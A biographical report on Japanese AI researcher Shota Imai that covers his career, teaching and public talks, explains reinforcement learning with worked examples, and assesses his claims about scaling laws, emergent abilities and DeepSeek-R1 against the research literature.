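# Shota Imai: reinforcement learning researcher and public explainer of generative AI in Japan

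## Who Shota Imai is and what posts he has held

Shota Imai (今井翔太, born 1994) is a Japanese AI researcher and author who regularly explains generative AI to the public. He trained in reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from the resulting rewards, and received a doctorate in engineering from the University of Tokyo in March 2024. Since then he has founded the company GenesisAI and become a visiting professor at the Japan Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (JAIST), a graduate university in his home prefecture of Ishikawa. He is more widely known for a bestselling paperback and for his appearances on television and before ministries and parliament.

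Following Imai's work requires a few terms. Generative AI produces text, images, sound or video after learning from large amounts of such material. A large language model (LLM) is a generative AI trained to continue text, and ChatGPT runs on one. An AI agent uses a generative model and tools to carry out a task in many steps. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual work.

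In *生成AIで世界はこう変わる* ("How generative AI will change the world"), his slides for a lecture at the Finance Ministry in June 2025, Imai says that a generative model takes an instruction, produces something and stops, while an agent can keep going. An agent asked to look into a company's shares, for example, opens the browser and the office software and does the work itself. His example from software development is Devin, a commercial agent that takes a request over a workplace chat program, writes the code and puts the finished site or program online. The same slides list dates by which well-known figures expect AGI, but don't define what would count as reaching it.

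Timing probably explains much of why ministries and broadcasters call on Imai in particular. His book went on sale on 7 January 2024, according to *生成AIとの付き合い方を考える* (2025), an introduction to the book for students by IEICE, Japan's electronics and communications engineering society. ChatGPT was then little more than a year old, and Imai was about to finish a doctorate in AI. Later that year his speciality, reinforcement learning, moved to the centre of the field. OpenAI's o1 and then the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 used it on a large scale to make language models reason for longer before they answer. When Imai explains this shift to the Finance Ministry audience, he notes in brackets that reinforcement learning is his field.

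In August 2024, Imai addressed an education ministry panel on AI in schools. In *生成AIの現在地と未来及び教育への影響* ("The present and future of generative AI and its effects on education"), Imai (2024) told the panel that he was speaking as a researcher and not for his company. He promised a balanced view of the field because people from the firms and research groups whose work he was describing were present. However, his company had been founded the month before, and in the 2025 slides he describes his role on an education ministry panel as "executive/researcher".

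### From competitive gaming to AI

Imai told the Finance Ministry audience that he was a video gamer before he became a researcher, and that he reached seventh in a world ranking. He did not name the game, the year, or the body that kept the ranking. He said that playing at the top level made him feel the limits of the human brain, which led him to leave gaming for AI.

He gave a similar motive a year earlier, when the journalist Keitaro Ito interviewed him for a careers magazine for high-school students. According to the profile beside Ito's *生成AIによって未来の仕事はどう変わる？* (2024) ("How will generative AI change the work of the future?"), he wanted to use AI to create remarkable things that people could not think up themselves. The profile doesn't mention gaming, but the idea is the same, that a machine might go beyond the limits of human thought.

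Outside evidence suggests that Imai is a very committed gamer, but it does not confirm that he ever ranked seventh in the world at any game. He once interviewed Naoki Yoshida, the producer and director of the online role-playing game *Final Fantasy XIV*, about the use of AI in game development. A fan of the game who writes as twirle translated part of the conversation into English. In the introduction to the *Translated Interview with Naoki Yoshida on AI in Game Development*, twirle credits Imai with 3,000 hours of play over three and a half years, or more than two hours a day, and with clearing several "Ultimates", fights that were the hardest content in the game in their day.

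### The doctorate and the Matsuo Lab

Imai took his doctorate in the Department of Technology Management for Innovation, part of the University of Tokyo's School of Engineering. The department covers the management of technology, but it also houses one of the best-known AI groups in Japan, led by Yutaka Matsuo, and Imai is a graduate of that group. It is now called the Matsuo-Iwasawa Lab, after Matsuo and his colleague Yusuke Iwasawa, though most people still say Matsuo Lab. Imai's main posts are now elsewhere, but he still does some teaching at the university.

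The Department of Technology Management for Innovation's one-page introduction to the lab, *松尾・岩澤研究室 人工知能の研究とスタートアップのエコシステム作り* (2021), lists 19 doctoral students, 11 master's students and 4 undergraduates. A standard three-year doctorate ending in March 2024 would have begun in April 2021, which would make Imai one of the 19. The lab's main research aim was to build world models, which learn how an environment behaves well enough to predict what will happen next in it. The lab also worked on image recognition, language, generative models, web engineering and deep reinforcement learning, which was Imai's area. It ran joint projects with companies, including Toyota and the bank Mizuho, in areas such as robotics, chemical plants and finance.

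Research is only part of what the lab does. The second half of the document's title translates as "building a startup ecosystem", and Matsuo has long planned for the lab's activities to support one another. In an interview for prospective researchers, he calls basic research the origin of everything the lab does. Matsuo Lab says it aims to make Hongo, the district around the university's main campus, a rival to Silicon Valley. Its introductory slide deck sets out the plan as a loop in which research feeds advanced courses and joint projects with industry, some of the people involved start companies, and those companies send money and know-how back to the university to support more research.

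By 2021 many startups had come out of the lab, and some were listed on the stock market. The lab reserves the label "Matsuo Lab Startup" for companies founded by its graduates or with their support that share its philosophy and that it has selected for their growth potential.

The Matsuo Lab opened its courses to outsiders in 2014. They are mostly online and mostly free, and they take anyone from junior high school pupils to working adults. Matsuo Lab's *Lecture Overview* describes young researchers and enrolled students writing the materials and giving the lectures, with former course members helping as teaching assistants. Doctoral students at the lab can therefore write a course, whereas at many universities they mark exercises for somebody else's. Imai did this kind of work in deep reinforcement learning from 2020. The department also counted AI books and textbooks among the lab's output,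 alongside research papers, which suited a student who wanted to write as well as teach.

When Imai taught in these courses as a student, they reached thousands of people a year, and most of their growth came after he received his doctorate in March 2024. Around 2021, Matsuo Lab put attendance at more than 2,000 people a year. The cumulative total since 2014 had passed 12,000 by fiscal 2023, which ended in March 2024. According to Matsuo Lab's *Matsuo-Iwasawa Laboratory at the University of Tokyo Expands “GCI World” AI Education* (2026), the lab taught 27,000 students in fiscal 2024 and more than 70,000 in fiscal 2025, and it wants to reach 200,000 in fiscal 2026. It now offers over 30 courses a year, and an English version of its data science course has about 25,000 students in around 100 countries. These are the lab's own counts, and it gives no figures for how many students finish.

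The lab's standing with government helps explain why officials would listen to one of its graduates. According to Matsuo Lab, Matsuo joined the prime minister's council on a "new form of capitalism" in October 2021 and the government's AI strategy council in May 2023. The lab also reports that Shigeru Ishiba, while prime minister, attended an intensive course on generative AI there with members of the cabinet. Ishiba also announced a plan to train 30,000 AI specialists in Africa in collaboration with the lab. In 2026 Matsuo Lab reported that Matsuo had been appointed to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a United Nations body. Imai was not responsible for any of this, but a ministry official looking for a young researcher to explain language models to a committee would already know the lab and would likely count a doctorate from it in the researcher's favor.

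### GenesisAI and JAIST

Imai founded GenesisAI in July 2024, four months after his doctorate, and is its president and chief executive. Matsuo Lab graduates are almost expected to start a company, although none of his published profiles describes GenesisAI as one of the lab's selected startups. There is no reliable information about what the company makes or sells, and no sign that his posts changed during 2026.

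Imai has been a visiting professor at JAIST since 2025. Japanese universities generally give this title to outside experts who lecture or collaborate without joining the permanent staff, so it does not imply a full-time post. On 14 February 2025 he spoke about the future of generative AI at a JAIST symposium for its doctoral training programmes. The event flyer (JAIST, 2025) describes him as the head of GenesisAI and does not mention a professorship, so the appointment may have come after the talk.

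He has changed the way he introduces himself since then. The cover of the education ministry slides from August 2024 lists GenesisAI as his only affiliation. By June 2025, his JAIST title came before the company. The press also tends to emphasize his academic role. In November 2026, Forbes JAPAN brought him together with the novelist Toh EnJoe, who wrote scripts for the television version of *Ghost in the Shell*, to discuss the science-fiction series. The introduction to *作家・円城塔とAI研究者・今井翔太が語る「AI、創作、そして『攻殻機動隊』」* (2026) describes Imai as a 32-year-old researcher at the forefront of academic AI research and doesn't mention the company.

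### How well the sources support the biography

Much of the public information about Imai's career comes from Imai himself. The two fullest accounts are the slides he presented at the education and finance ministries. Both ministries have posted the slides on their websites, but that does not mean they checked his CV, so this report treats the slides as his own account.

The JAIST flyer is better evidence, because a university issued it under its own name. It confirms his 2024 doctorate from the Matsuo Lab and his work on multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several learners act in the same environment and affect one another's results. But its description of the doctorate is worded much like his slides, and event organisers often print the biography a speaker sends them. Ito's interview is more independent evidence on one point, that he was at the Matsuo Lab shortly before he graduated.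 The magazine came out on 1 April 2024, just after the doctorate, but it printed people's positions at the time of the interview, so the dates do not conflict.

| Career fact | Imai's own slides | Other sources |
|---|---|---|
| Born in 1994 in Kanazawa | 2024 and 2025 | JAIST; the age in Forbes JAPAN fits |
| Ranked seventh in the world in a game | 2025 only | None known; twirle supports heavy play |
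| Doctorate at the Matsuo Lab, March 2024 | 2024 and 2025 | JAIST, for the year; Ito, for the lab |
| Founded GenesisAI in July 2024 | 2024 and 2025 | JAIST, for his position but not the date |
| Visiting professor at JAIST from 2025 | 2025 only | None known |

Imai's doctorate and his position at GenesisAI seem well established. He is the only source for his professorship, but it is very probably real, because he put it on the cover of a presentation to a government ministry, where a false title would be easy to expose. His gaming rank can't be checked without knowing the game, so it is best described as his own claim.

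The slides contain mistakes, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on any single detail in them. One page of the 2025 set shows Yann LeCun twice, the second time described as a Turing Award winner at the University of Montreal, which must mean Yoshua Bengio. The 2024 set once credits Google's Gemma 2 model to OpenAI. These look like the mistakes of someone who prepares many talks in a hurry, and they have no direct bearing on his CV.

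At least two other men share his name. Science Tokyo's *IMAI SHOTA* is the staff entry for one, who works on nano-scale sensing at the Institute of Science Tokyo, and the other is an anime director. The sensing researcher is more likely to be confused with him, because a search for scientific papers by "Shota Imai" can easily mix the two men's publications.

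## Research and teaching in reinforcement learning

Imai took his doctorate in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trying to improve a score. This method doesn't need examples to copy, unlike the first stage of training a language model, in which the model learns to imitate text that people wrote.

### How a program learns from rewards

When a program has to find its way out of a maze, its state is the square it stands on, and an action is a move such as going left. After each action, the program lands in a new state and receives a numerical reward, which might be 1 at the exit and 0 everywhere else. An episode is one run from the entrance to the exit.

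The program tries to maximise the discounted return, which is the sum of all future rewards, with later ones counting for less: r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. Maximising only the immediate reward would be useless here, because almost every move earns 0 but still matters. With γ = 0.9, an exit reward of 1 adds 0.9² = 0.81 to the return if it arrives on the third move, but only about 0.39 if it arrives on the tenth, so shorter routes give a higher return.

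Q-learning is one of the simplest ways to do this. The program keeps a table with one entry, Q, for every pair of state and action. Each entry estimates the return from taking that action in that state and then acting as well as possible. After every move, the program corrects the entry it has just used:

Q ← Q + α(r + γ max Q′ − Q)

Here r is the reward just received, and max Q′ is the highest entry for the new state. The sum r + γ max Q′ is a new estimate of the move's value, and the bracket is the gap between that and the old estimate. The learning rate α sets how much of the gap to close. A small α keeps one lucky result from overriding what the program learned before.

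Suppose the entry for "go left" on the square next to the exit is 0.5, α is 0.1, and the program goes left, gets out and receives a reward of 1. The episode is over, so there is no next-state value to add. The new entry is 0.5 + 0.1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.55.

In the next episode, the update reaches one square further back. If the entry for the move leading to that square is 0.2 and the program makes that move, the reward is 0, but the best entry on the new square is now 0.55. With γ = 0.9, the new estimate is therefore 0.495, and the entry rises to about 0.23. Over many episodes, the value of the exit spreads back through the maze until even the first move has a sensible value.

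The program also has to explore, because if it always picks the action with the highest entry, it may never try a better one. Most versions therefore choose at random some of the time. A table only works for small problems, so deep reinforcement learning, which Imai has taught, replaces it with a neural network that can estimate values for states it has not encountered. Other methods adjust the probability of each action directly instead of estimating values, and developers usually apply reinforcement learning to language models this way.

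### Why several learners make it harder

A small game shows why multi-agent learning, Imai's speciality, is difficult. Two agents each choose left or right without seeing the other's choice, and both earn 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. If its partner goes left 80% of the time, an agent earns an average of 0.8 by going left and 0.2 by going right. If the partner then starts going left only 30% of the time, those averages change to 0.3 and 0.7, even though the rules of the game are the same.

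This breaks Q-learning's assumption that the environment stays the same while the program learns about it. An agent might have correctly learned values of 0.8 for left and 0.2 for right before the shift. With α = 0.1, its estimate for left drops on average to 0.75 after one more try and to about 0.47 after ten, and eventually settles around 0.3. Its estimate for right stays at 0.2 because the agent has had no reason to go right. It can keep going left for an average of 0.3 a round when right would give 0.7, until a run of bad luck or a random experiment leads it to try right.

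In practice the partner is usually learning too, and its behavior changes partly in response to the first agent's. Two agents that have just missed each other may both switch sides and miss each other again.

Many deep reinforcement learning systems store past moves and train on them repeatedly, which saves a lot of trial and error. When several agents learn at once, these records become outdated, because a move that worked with a partner earlier may fail after the partner's behaviour changes. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a survey of the theory, cites one remedy by Jakob Foerster and colleagues, who added information to each record showing how far training had progressed, so that the network could distinguish a partner's old behaviour from its current behaviour.

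One could instead treat the team as a single learner with one table, but the table grows very quickly with the number of agents. Ten agents with five actions each have 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million, joint actions in every state. A shared reward also makes it unclear which agents' actions contributed to it.

The problem comes up wherever machines have to coordinate with each other or with people. The studies cited in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a broader survey, include several on controlling traffic lights, one on keeping robots from colliding and one on coordination between people and AI.

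### Imai's thesis and papers

Imai's public profiles give almost no details of his own contribution to this field. JAIST mentions multi-agent reinforcement learning without elaborating. In the self-introduction for his Finance Ministry talk, Imai lists his books, courses and television appearances, but no research papers or thesis title. His thesis was probably about multi-agent learning, but neither profile describes its research question, method or findings.

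Imai may have published more than an English-language search would find, because doctoral students in Japan often present their work in Japanese at domestic conferences. Since 2013, Japan has also required universities to put new doctoral theses, or at least summaries, online, so the University of Tokyo should have some public record of his.

Recent papers from his former lab don't help show what he worked on there. The ten latest on the Department of Technology Management for Innovation's list of the lab's reinforcement learning research date from 2025 and 2026, after he had graduated, and none is his. They deal with subjects such as robot control and learning under safety constraints, and none has multi-agent learning in its title.

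Imai's interests seem to have broadened since his doctorate. By June 2025 he listed his research interests as reinforcement learning, generative AI and scientific discovery by AI, although he didn't name a project in any of the three. The doctorate is good evidence that he can do research in reinforcement learning, but the profiles don't show whether his results influenced anyone else's work.

### Courses and the Sutton and Barto translation

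Imai lists work on the Matsuo Lab's deep reinforcement learning course starting in 2020, with no end date. He doesn't specify whether he gave the lectures, wrote the materials or assisted. The Department of Technology Management for Innovation still lists the course among the lab's applied deep learning courses, alongside ones on world models and generative models.

*Robot Learning*, a course page from the university's robotics and AI group TRAIL, lists a short deep reinforcement learning summer school in 2020 and a spring seminar in 2021, without naming the lecturers. Deep reinforcement learning was still being taught in 2024, after Imai's doctorate, as one of three courses at Matsuo Lab's open summer school, along with generative models and machine learning for financial trading.

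From 2020 to 2022 Imai also taught in summer AI seminars for students at *kosen*, Japanese technical colleges that train engineers over five years from the age of about 15. Matsuo Lab already had ties to these colleges. *2020年度 研究室紹介 松尾研究室* (2020), the lab's short introduction for prospective students, mentions DCON, a deep learning contest for kosen students, among the events the lab organises.

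Imai's other teaching includes lectures at Nagoya University, the University of Electro-Communications in Tokyo and JAIST. In 2025 he taught in AI Business Insights, part of a University of Tokyo programme on AI and management. This teaching is closer to the talks he gives to companies and officials than to technical topics such as Q-learning.

Imai says he has been involved in the AI education of more than 10,000 people. Matsuo Lab reported in 2020 that it had taught AI to more than 3,000 people, and its total had passed 12,000 by March 2024. All of its courses together therefore taught roughly 9,000 people over most of Imai's time as a doctoral student, and a specialised course in reinforcement learning can have accounted for only some of them.

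The figure of 10,000 is still believable, because it covers the period up to June 2025, after the lab's courses had grown sharply, and includes other universities. But "involved in" could cover everyone enrolled on a course to which he contributed a single session, so the figure doesn't necessarily mean that 10,000 people studied reinforcement learning under him.

Imai also helped translate the field's standard textbook, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's *Reinforcement Learning*, into Japanese. The book first came out in 1998, and a much larger second edition followed in 2018. Sutton and Barto received the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work in the field. Their book starts with the simplest case, a choice between several slot machines with unknown payouts, and builds up to Q-learning and then to methods that use neural networks. Imai lists it among his translations but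 doesn't state which edition or how much of it he translated.

Translating this book requires following every derivation and choosing Japanese terms that students will then use, so the translation is good evidence that he knows the fundamentals. It isn't original research, but it has probably reached more people who went on to work in the field than his thesis has.

### From better manners to better reasoning

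Imai argues that in the first years of the generative AI boom, developers used reinforcement learning to adjust a language model's output, for example to keep it within ethical bounds. He says that from late 2024 they began using it to improve the model's core ability. He calls reinforcement learning the last piece on the way to AGI.

Broadly, in the earlier use, people compared pairs of answers and marked the one they preferred. Developers trained a second model to predict those preferences, then used its predictions as the reward for the language model. The method made chatbots more polite, more helpful and less likely to give dangerous instructions, but its purpose was to bring out good behaviour in a model that had already learned most of what it knew from text.

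According to Imai, earlier models knew a great deal but did badly on problems that required thought, and there were signs that more of the same training would not fix this. Imai credits the reinforcement learning behind OpenAI's o1 and o3 and DeepSeek-R1 with bringing out reasoning and long-term planning that the older training could not produce. He quotes David Silver, who led development of the Go program AlphaGo at Google DeepMind. Silver told a conference in August 2024 that good human data had run out and that reinforcement learning was the approach that could keep scaling.

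OpenAI published few details of how it trained o1, so DeepSeek's work is the better test. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper Imai cites, describes an experimental model called R1-Zero. DeepSeek started with a model that had only learned to continue text, and skipped the usual step of training it on worked solutions. It then gave the model problems whose answers a computer could check, mainly in mathematics and programming, and rewarded it for correct answers in the right format.

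In the terms of the maze, the state is the text so far and each action adds another piece of a word. Instead of using a table of values, R1-Zero wrote a group of answers to each question, and training made the better-than-average ones more likely. If one answer in four is right, for instance, the average reward for correctness is 0.25. The right answer is 0.75 above average, so training raises its probability strongly. Each wrong answer is 0.25 below average, so training lowers its probability less strongly. There is only one learner and the marking scheme is fixed, so this training doesn't involve the changing partners found in Imai's own speciality.

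During training, R1-Zero's average score on a single attempt at the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Its answers also grew longer, although nobody had shown it how to reason at length. This strongly supports Imai's main point, since a change in manners alone would not enable a model to solve competition problems. The finished R1 is a less clear example because the researchers added supervised training on selected examples after finding that R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages.

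Imai is less reliable on the "aha moment", when, he tells his audience, a model trained this way breaks off to announce that it has understood and its thinking suddenly improves. DeepSeek's researchers use that phrase and give an example in which the model stops halfway through an equation and starts again. But their chart shows test scores climbing over thousands of training steps, with no leap at the "aha moment". Zichen Liu and colleagues found in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) that the model DeepSeek started from produced passages of this kind before any reinforcement learning.

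That finding raises a bigger question about whether the training creates new ability or makes a model better at using what it has. Yang Yue and colleagues tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). They gave models the same problems before and after reinforcement learning, with many attempts at each. The trained models solved more problems when only one attempt was counted, but the base models caught up and then overtook them over dozens or hundreds of attempts.

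A model that solves a problem only one time in 50 will usually fail on a single try, but it has a better than 99% chance of at least one success in 256 tries. Reinforcement learning can raise that success rate from one in 50 to nine in ten. It can also narrow the model's attempts to the approaches it uses most, so that it stops finding rare solutions to other problems. Yue and colleagues concluded that the original models could already produce most of the trained models' reasoning, and that training had made that reasoning more likely to appear.

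Even if that is right, users still benefit from the improvement. People usually ask a question once, and they can't pick out the one good answer among 256 unless they can check them all. The result also depends on how the developers trained the models. In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model for much longer and on a wider range of tasks than was usual. Their model succeeded on some of those tasks where the original had failed at every attempt, as one would expect if reinforcement learning can add new ability.

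Imai is therefore right that reinforcement learning went from shaping how models behave to improving what they can do, and he told officials this within months of DeepSeek's paper. He also claimed that it produces reasoning that other training could not, which went beyond what R1 had shown. The Nvidia result gives that claim some support, at least for long training runs.

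## Books, television and social media

Most people who know Imai's explanations of AI probably know him from his paperback, television or public conversations with better-known people. He also posts on X as @ImAI_Eruel, a handle that capitalises the "AI" in his surname. He gave both the account and his website when he introduced himself to the education ministry panel in August 2024, but his Finance Ministry profile from June 2025 lists only the website. Without a dated follower count, it's hard to tell whether he was already well known on X before the book came out or gained his following there because of it.

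### The book

Imai's book *生成AIで世界はこう変わる* is a *shinsho*, a cheap, pocket-sized format that Japanese publishers use for non-fiction aimed at general readers. SB Creative published it at 256 pages and ¥990. Imai reused the title for his Finance Ministry talk. In an introduction to the book for IEICE, Keita Takahashi of Nagoya University writes that it covers both the technology and its effects on society.

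Imai explains neural networks, transformers and diffusion models without difficult theory or mathematics. A neural network passes numbers through layers of simple units, and training adjusts the strengths of the connections between units to improve the output. These strengths are the model's parameters.

The transformer is the type of network behind most language models. For each word, it calculates how much weight to give the others. In "the cat drank the milk because it was thirsty", a transformer processing "it" might give "cat" a weight of 0.7 and "milk" a weight of 0.1, so the information it passes on about "it" comes mostly from "cat". Diffusion models make pictures. They are trained to predict the random noise that has been added to images. To make a new picture, they start from pure noise and remove a little at a time, guided by the user's text.

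The material on society covers software development, customer service, art and medicine. Takahashi says Imai draws on recent academic research here and ends with the longer future of people living alongside AI. The book also discusses how readers feel when they learn that a machine wrote what they have been reading. Near the end of his review, Takahashi asks his own readers how they would react if it turned out to be AI-generated.

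Imai must have finished the book by late 2023, so its account of work predates the coding agent Devin and reasoning models such as o1. The talk of the same name partly updates the book, with about a quarter of its slides on agents.

Takahashi finds the book easy to read and technically accurate throughout, and recommends it to beginners and to people who know a little and want to learn more. He works in a technical field, which gives some reason to trust his judgment of its accuracy. But he was recommending a book to students, so he had little reason to look for faults.

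Imai reports 100,000 copies of the book and calls it the best-selling book at the University of Tokyo, though he doesn't give a period or name a shop. Japanese publishers usually count copies printed, so the number sold may be somewhat lower. 100,000 copies in under 18 months is still a lot for a book about technology, and it is several times the number of people the Matsuo Lab's courses had taught by the time he graduated.

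### Textbooks, white papers and a magazine

Imai also lists among his books the third edition of the official textbook for the G-test and the *AI White Paper 2022*, a survey of the field. Both are collective works, and he doesn't specify which parts he wrote. The G-test is a Japanese exam in the basics of deep learning for people who use AI at work but don't necessarily build it. The Japan Deep Learning Association runs the exam. Imai's former supervisor, Yutaka Matsuo, has chaired the association since 2017, according to Matsuo's slides for a talk in March 2025.

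He claims only supervision or cooperation on two other publications: the government's 2024 white paper on information and communications, and the March 2025 issue of the popular science magazine *Newton*. Those roles could mean anything from checking a draft to answering a few questions. With his share of the Sutton and Barto translation, his work ranges from a graduate textbook to a magazine that schoolchildren read, which is unusual for someone who had held a doctorate for little more than a year.

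### Television and public conversations

In February 2024, a month after the book came out, Imai held a public conversation with the novelist Rie Kudan. She had just won the Akutagawa Prize, Japan's best-known award for new fiction, for *東京都同情塔* ("Tokyo Sympathy Tower"), a novel about a luxurious prison in which characters talk to a generative AI. At the press conference, Kudan said that about 5% of the text came from AI. She recalled in *わたしの「AI観」* ("My view of AI"), an October 2024 magazine feature, that the remark drew more attention than she had expected. She has explained that the AI-written passages were the fictional AI's replies.

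In the same feature, Kudan says that desire is one difference between people and AI, and that she at least wants to express something. Imai puts more weight on the audience for creative work. He told the education ministry panel that the best illustrators would keep their standing even if AI outperformed them, as top athletes and players of shogi (Japanese chess) have. That's plausible for people at the top, but it's little comfort to illustrators who live on routine commissions. Imai himself expects AI to make most differences in ability matter less.

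Imai appeared in May 2024 on *カズレーザーと学ぶ。* ("Learning with Kazlaser"), a Nippon TV show in which experts teach a comedian about their subjects. In June he spoke with Takeshi Okada, a former coach of Japan's national football team, at an event held by the software company Atlassian. He has also lectured at a Toyota research institute, where a former Toyota chairman was present. Imai himself is the source for these appearances, but they were public events and he shows photographs of them.

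Imai also spoke with Toh EnJoe, another Akutagawa winner, in November 2026. Forbes JAPAN presents the two men as devoted fans of *Ghost in the Shell* speaking to each other for the first time. In these conversations, Imai is usually the AI expert opposite someone the audience already knows, which probably helps him reach people who would never read a book about AI.

Imai says he also appeared on television to explain DeepSeek on 27 January 2025, though he doesn't name the programme. DeepSeek had released its R1 model that month, and on the 27th investors sold shares in Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI. Imai says Nvidia lost ¥90 trillion in market value, twice the value of Toyota, and that this was the largest such loss in American history.

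He says the panic arose because R1 was among the best models in the world, it was very cheap to make, DeepSeek had published its methods, and anyone could adapt the model and use it commercially. He describes hopes that developers could match o1 for a few per cent of its cost. That comparison is unreliable because OpenAI never published what o1 cost, and DeepSeek's widely quoted figure of about $5.6 million covered only the final training run of the model underneath R1, not the earlier research and failed experiments.

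Imai is good at finding comparisons that a Japanese audience will recognise. He says reasoning models can answer 80% to 90% of the questions in the University of Tokyo's entrance exam. To explain why agents struggle with office work, he says engineers have to build human-shaped robots to use stairs and doors because these suit human bodies. Agents face the same problem in offices, he says, because people designed PDFs, search engines and approval steps for other people. This explanation is clear and correct, and it needs no technical background. Two of his other simplifications, which he links to the book, are less accurate.

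### Does performance rise "without limit"?

Imai told the Finance Ministry audience that AI's performance rises "without limit" according to a power law as developers increase data, computation and the number of parameters. He added that performance may depend mainly on how much money a developer can spend, and that difficult theory and clever algorithms may not matter much.

This is a version of the scaling law that Jared Kaplan and colleagues described in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), which Imai cites. They trained language models of many sizes, up to about 1.5 billion parameters, and measured each model's loss on unseen text. Loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the piece of text that came next. A loss of 3 means the model typically gave the right continuation a probability of about 5%.

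When Kaplan and colleagues divided the computation sensibly between model size and data, the loss L fell with the computation C like this:

L ∝ C^(−0.05)

Ten times the computation therefore multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a cut of about 11%. A loss of 3 becomes 2.67, and the typical probability of the right continuation rises from 5% to about 7%. Another 11% cut takes another tenfold increase. Halving the loss would take 2²⁰, or about a million, times the computation.

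The slogan leaves out both this drawback and the limit on how far loss can fall. Loss can't go below zero, and it can't reach zero on real text because nobody can be certain which word a writer will choose next. Kaplan and colleagues themselves noted that the curve would have to flatten eventually.

Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind put the floor into the formula in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), usually called the Chinchilla paper after the model they trained:

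L = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of pieces of text in the training data. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion pieces, which gives a loss of about 1.94. Making both ten times larger takes roughly a hundred times the computation and lowers the loss to about 1.81. Increasing them further can't bring the loss below 1.69. Other researchers have since disputed the exact numbers, but their versions also have a minimum loss.

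Small reductions in loss have come with large gains in what models can do, because the parts of a text that models learn to predict last are often the hard ones, such as the next line of a proof. Imai's audience wanted to know whether bigger models would keep getting more useful, and on that question his answer was much closer to the truth than a prediction that progress was about to stop.

The part about algorithms is harder to defend, and some of the best evidence against it is in Imai's own talks. In 2024 he told the education ministry panel that small models such as Google's Gemma 2 and Microsoft's Phi-3, with between 2 and 27 billion parameters, performed as well as models from a year earlier with tens of billions to a trillion. He credited techniques such as distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one's output, and training on more data than the Chinchilla rule recommends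 for a model of that size. DeepSeek's low costs, which he explained on television, are further evidence against the part about algorithms.

He also says in the Finance Ministry talk that the gains from scaling up training are slowing, a few slides after saying that they have no limit. He offers a second scaling law as a way to keep improving models, under which performance rises without limit as a model gets more time to think. These gains also require more and more computation. OpenAI's charts for o1 show accuracy on a mathematics exam rising by roughly equal steps each time the computation is multiplied by the same factor, and accuracy cannot exceed 100%.

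"Performance keeps improving as long as developers can afford much larger increases each time" would have been accurate and not much harder for a lay audience to follow.

### Do new abilities appear suddenly?

When Imai spoke to the education ministry panel, he listed logic and arithmetic among the weaknesses of language models, but said they were improving very quickly. One reason he gave was emergence, which he defined as new abilities appearing suddenly and discontinuously once a model has more than a certain number of parameters. He illustrated this with a chart from his book, based on *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) by Jason Wei and colleagues.

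Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. In their charts, accuracy on tasks such as arithmetic stays near zero or at the level of guessing as models grow, then climbs steeply.

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo objected in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). They argued that many of the jumps come from the way researchers mark the answers. Suppose a sum has a ten-digit answer and a model gets no credit unless every digit is right. If each digit has the same independent chance of being right, the chance of a perfect answer is that number to the power of ten:

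| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

If a model's accuracy on each digit rises steadily from 50% to 70%, it still looks very bad at addition, but an equally steady rise from 80% to 99% looks like a breakthrough.

Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on arithmetic with models from the GPT-3 family. When they gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, scores rose smoothly instead of jumping suddenly. In BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models, they found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two measures, one of them all-or-nothing. They also produced "emergent" abilities in image networks, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a harsh enough measure.

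A supporter of emergence can reply that the harsh measure is often the one that matters. A bank can't use a sum with nine correct digits out of ten. For someone deciding whether to rely on a model, the ability does appear over a fairly narrow range of model sizes, even if the underlying improvement is gradual.

There is also evidence that marking doesn't explain every case. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Zhengxiao Du and colleagues compared models by their loss instead of their size. On some tasks, performance stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell below a certain point, then improved. This happened even with smoother measures. The dispute has therefore narrowed since 2023 to whether the choice of measure accounts for all of the original examples or only many of them.

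Schaeffer and colleagues published their objection about eight months before Imai's book came out, and it won a prize that December at NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences. The following August, Imai was still presenting sudden jumps in ability to the ministry panel as an established phenomenon, without mentioning the objection. Whoever was right, a school planning around what AI can't do would have been wise to take seriously his practical point that weaknesses in arithmetic and logic could disappear quickly as models grew.

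## Advice to government and forecasts of AI progress

On 8 August 2024, Imai spoke to an education ministry panel that was revising the ministry's guidelines on generative AI in primary and secondary schools. The session included a hearing of experts and companies, so he was apparently an invited speaker. He was not one of the panel's 11 members, according to the ministry's outline, *初等中等教育段階における生成AIの利活用に関する検討会議について* (2024), though he later listed the panel among his activities in a way that could suggest he was. The members did include Mutsumi Imai, a Keio University professor who studies how children learn, and the two are easy to confuse in the ministry's papers because they share a surname.

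### Basic knowledge before AI skills

Imai wanted schools to make sure that pupils learn the compulsory curriculum, and to add only a minimum of AI literacy. He told the panel that he disagreed with the popular argument that schools should teach AI skills ahead of traditional subjects because people who use AI well will take other people's jobs.

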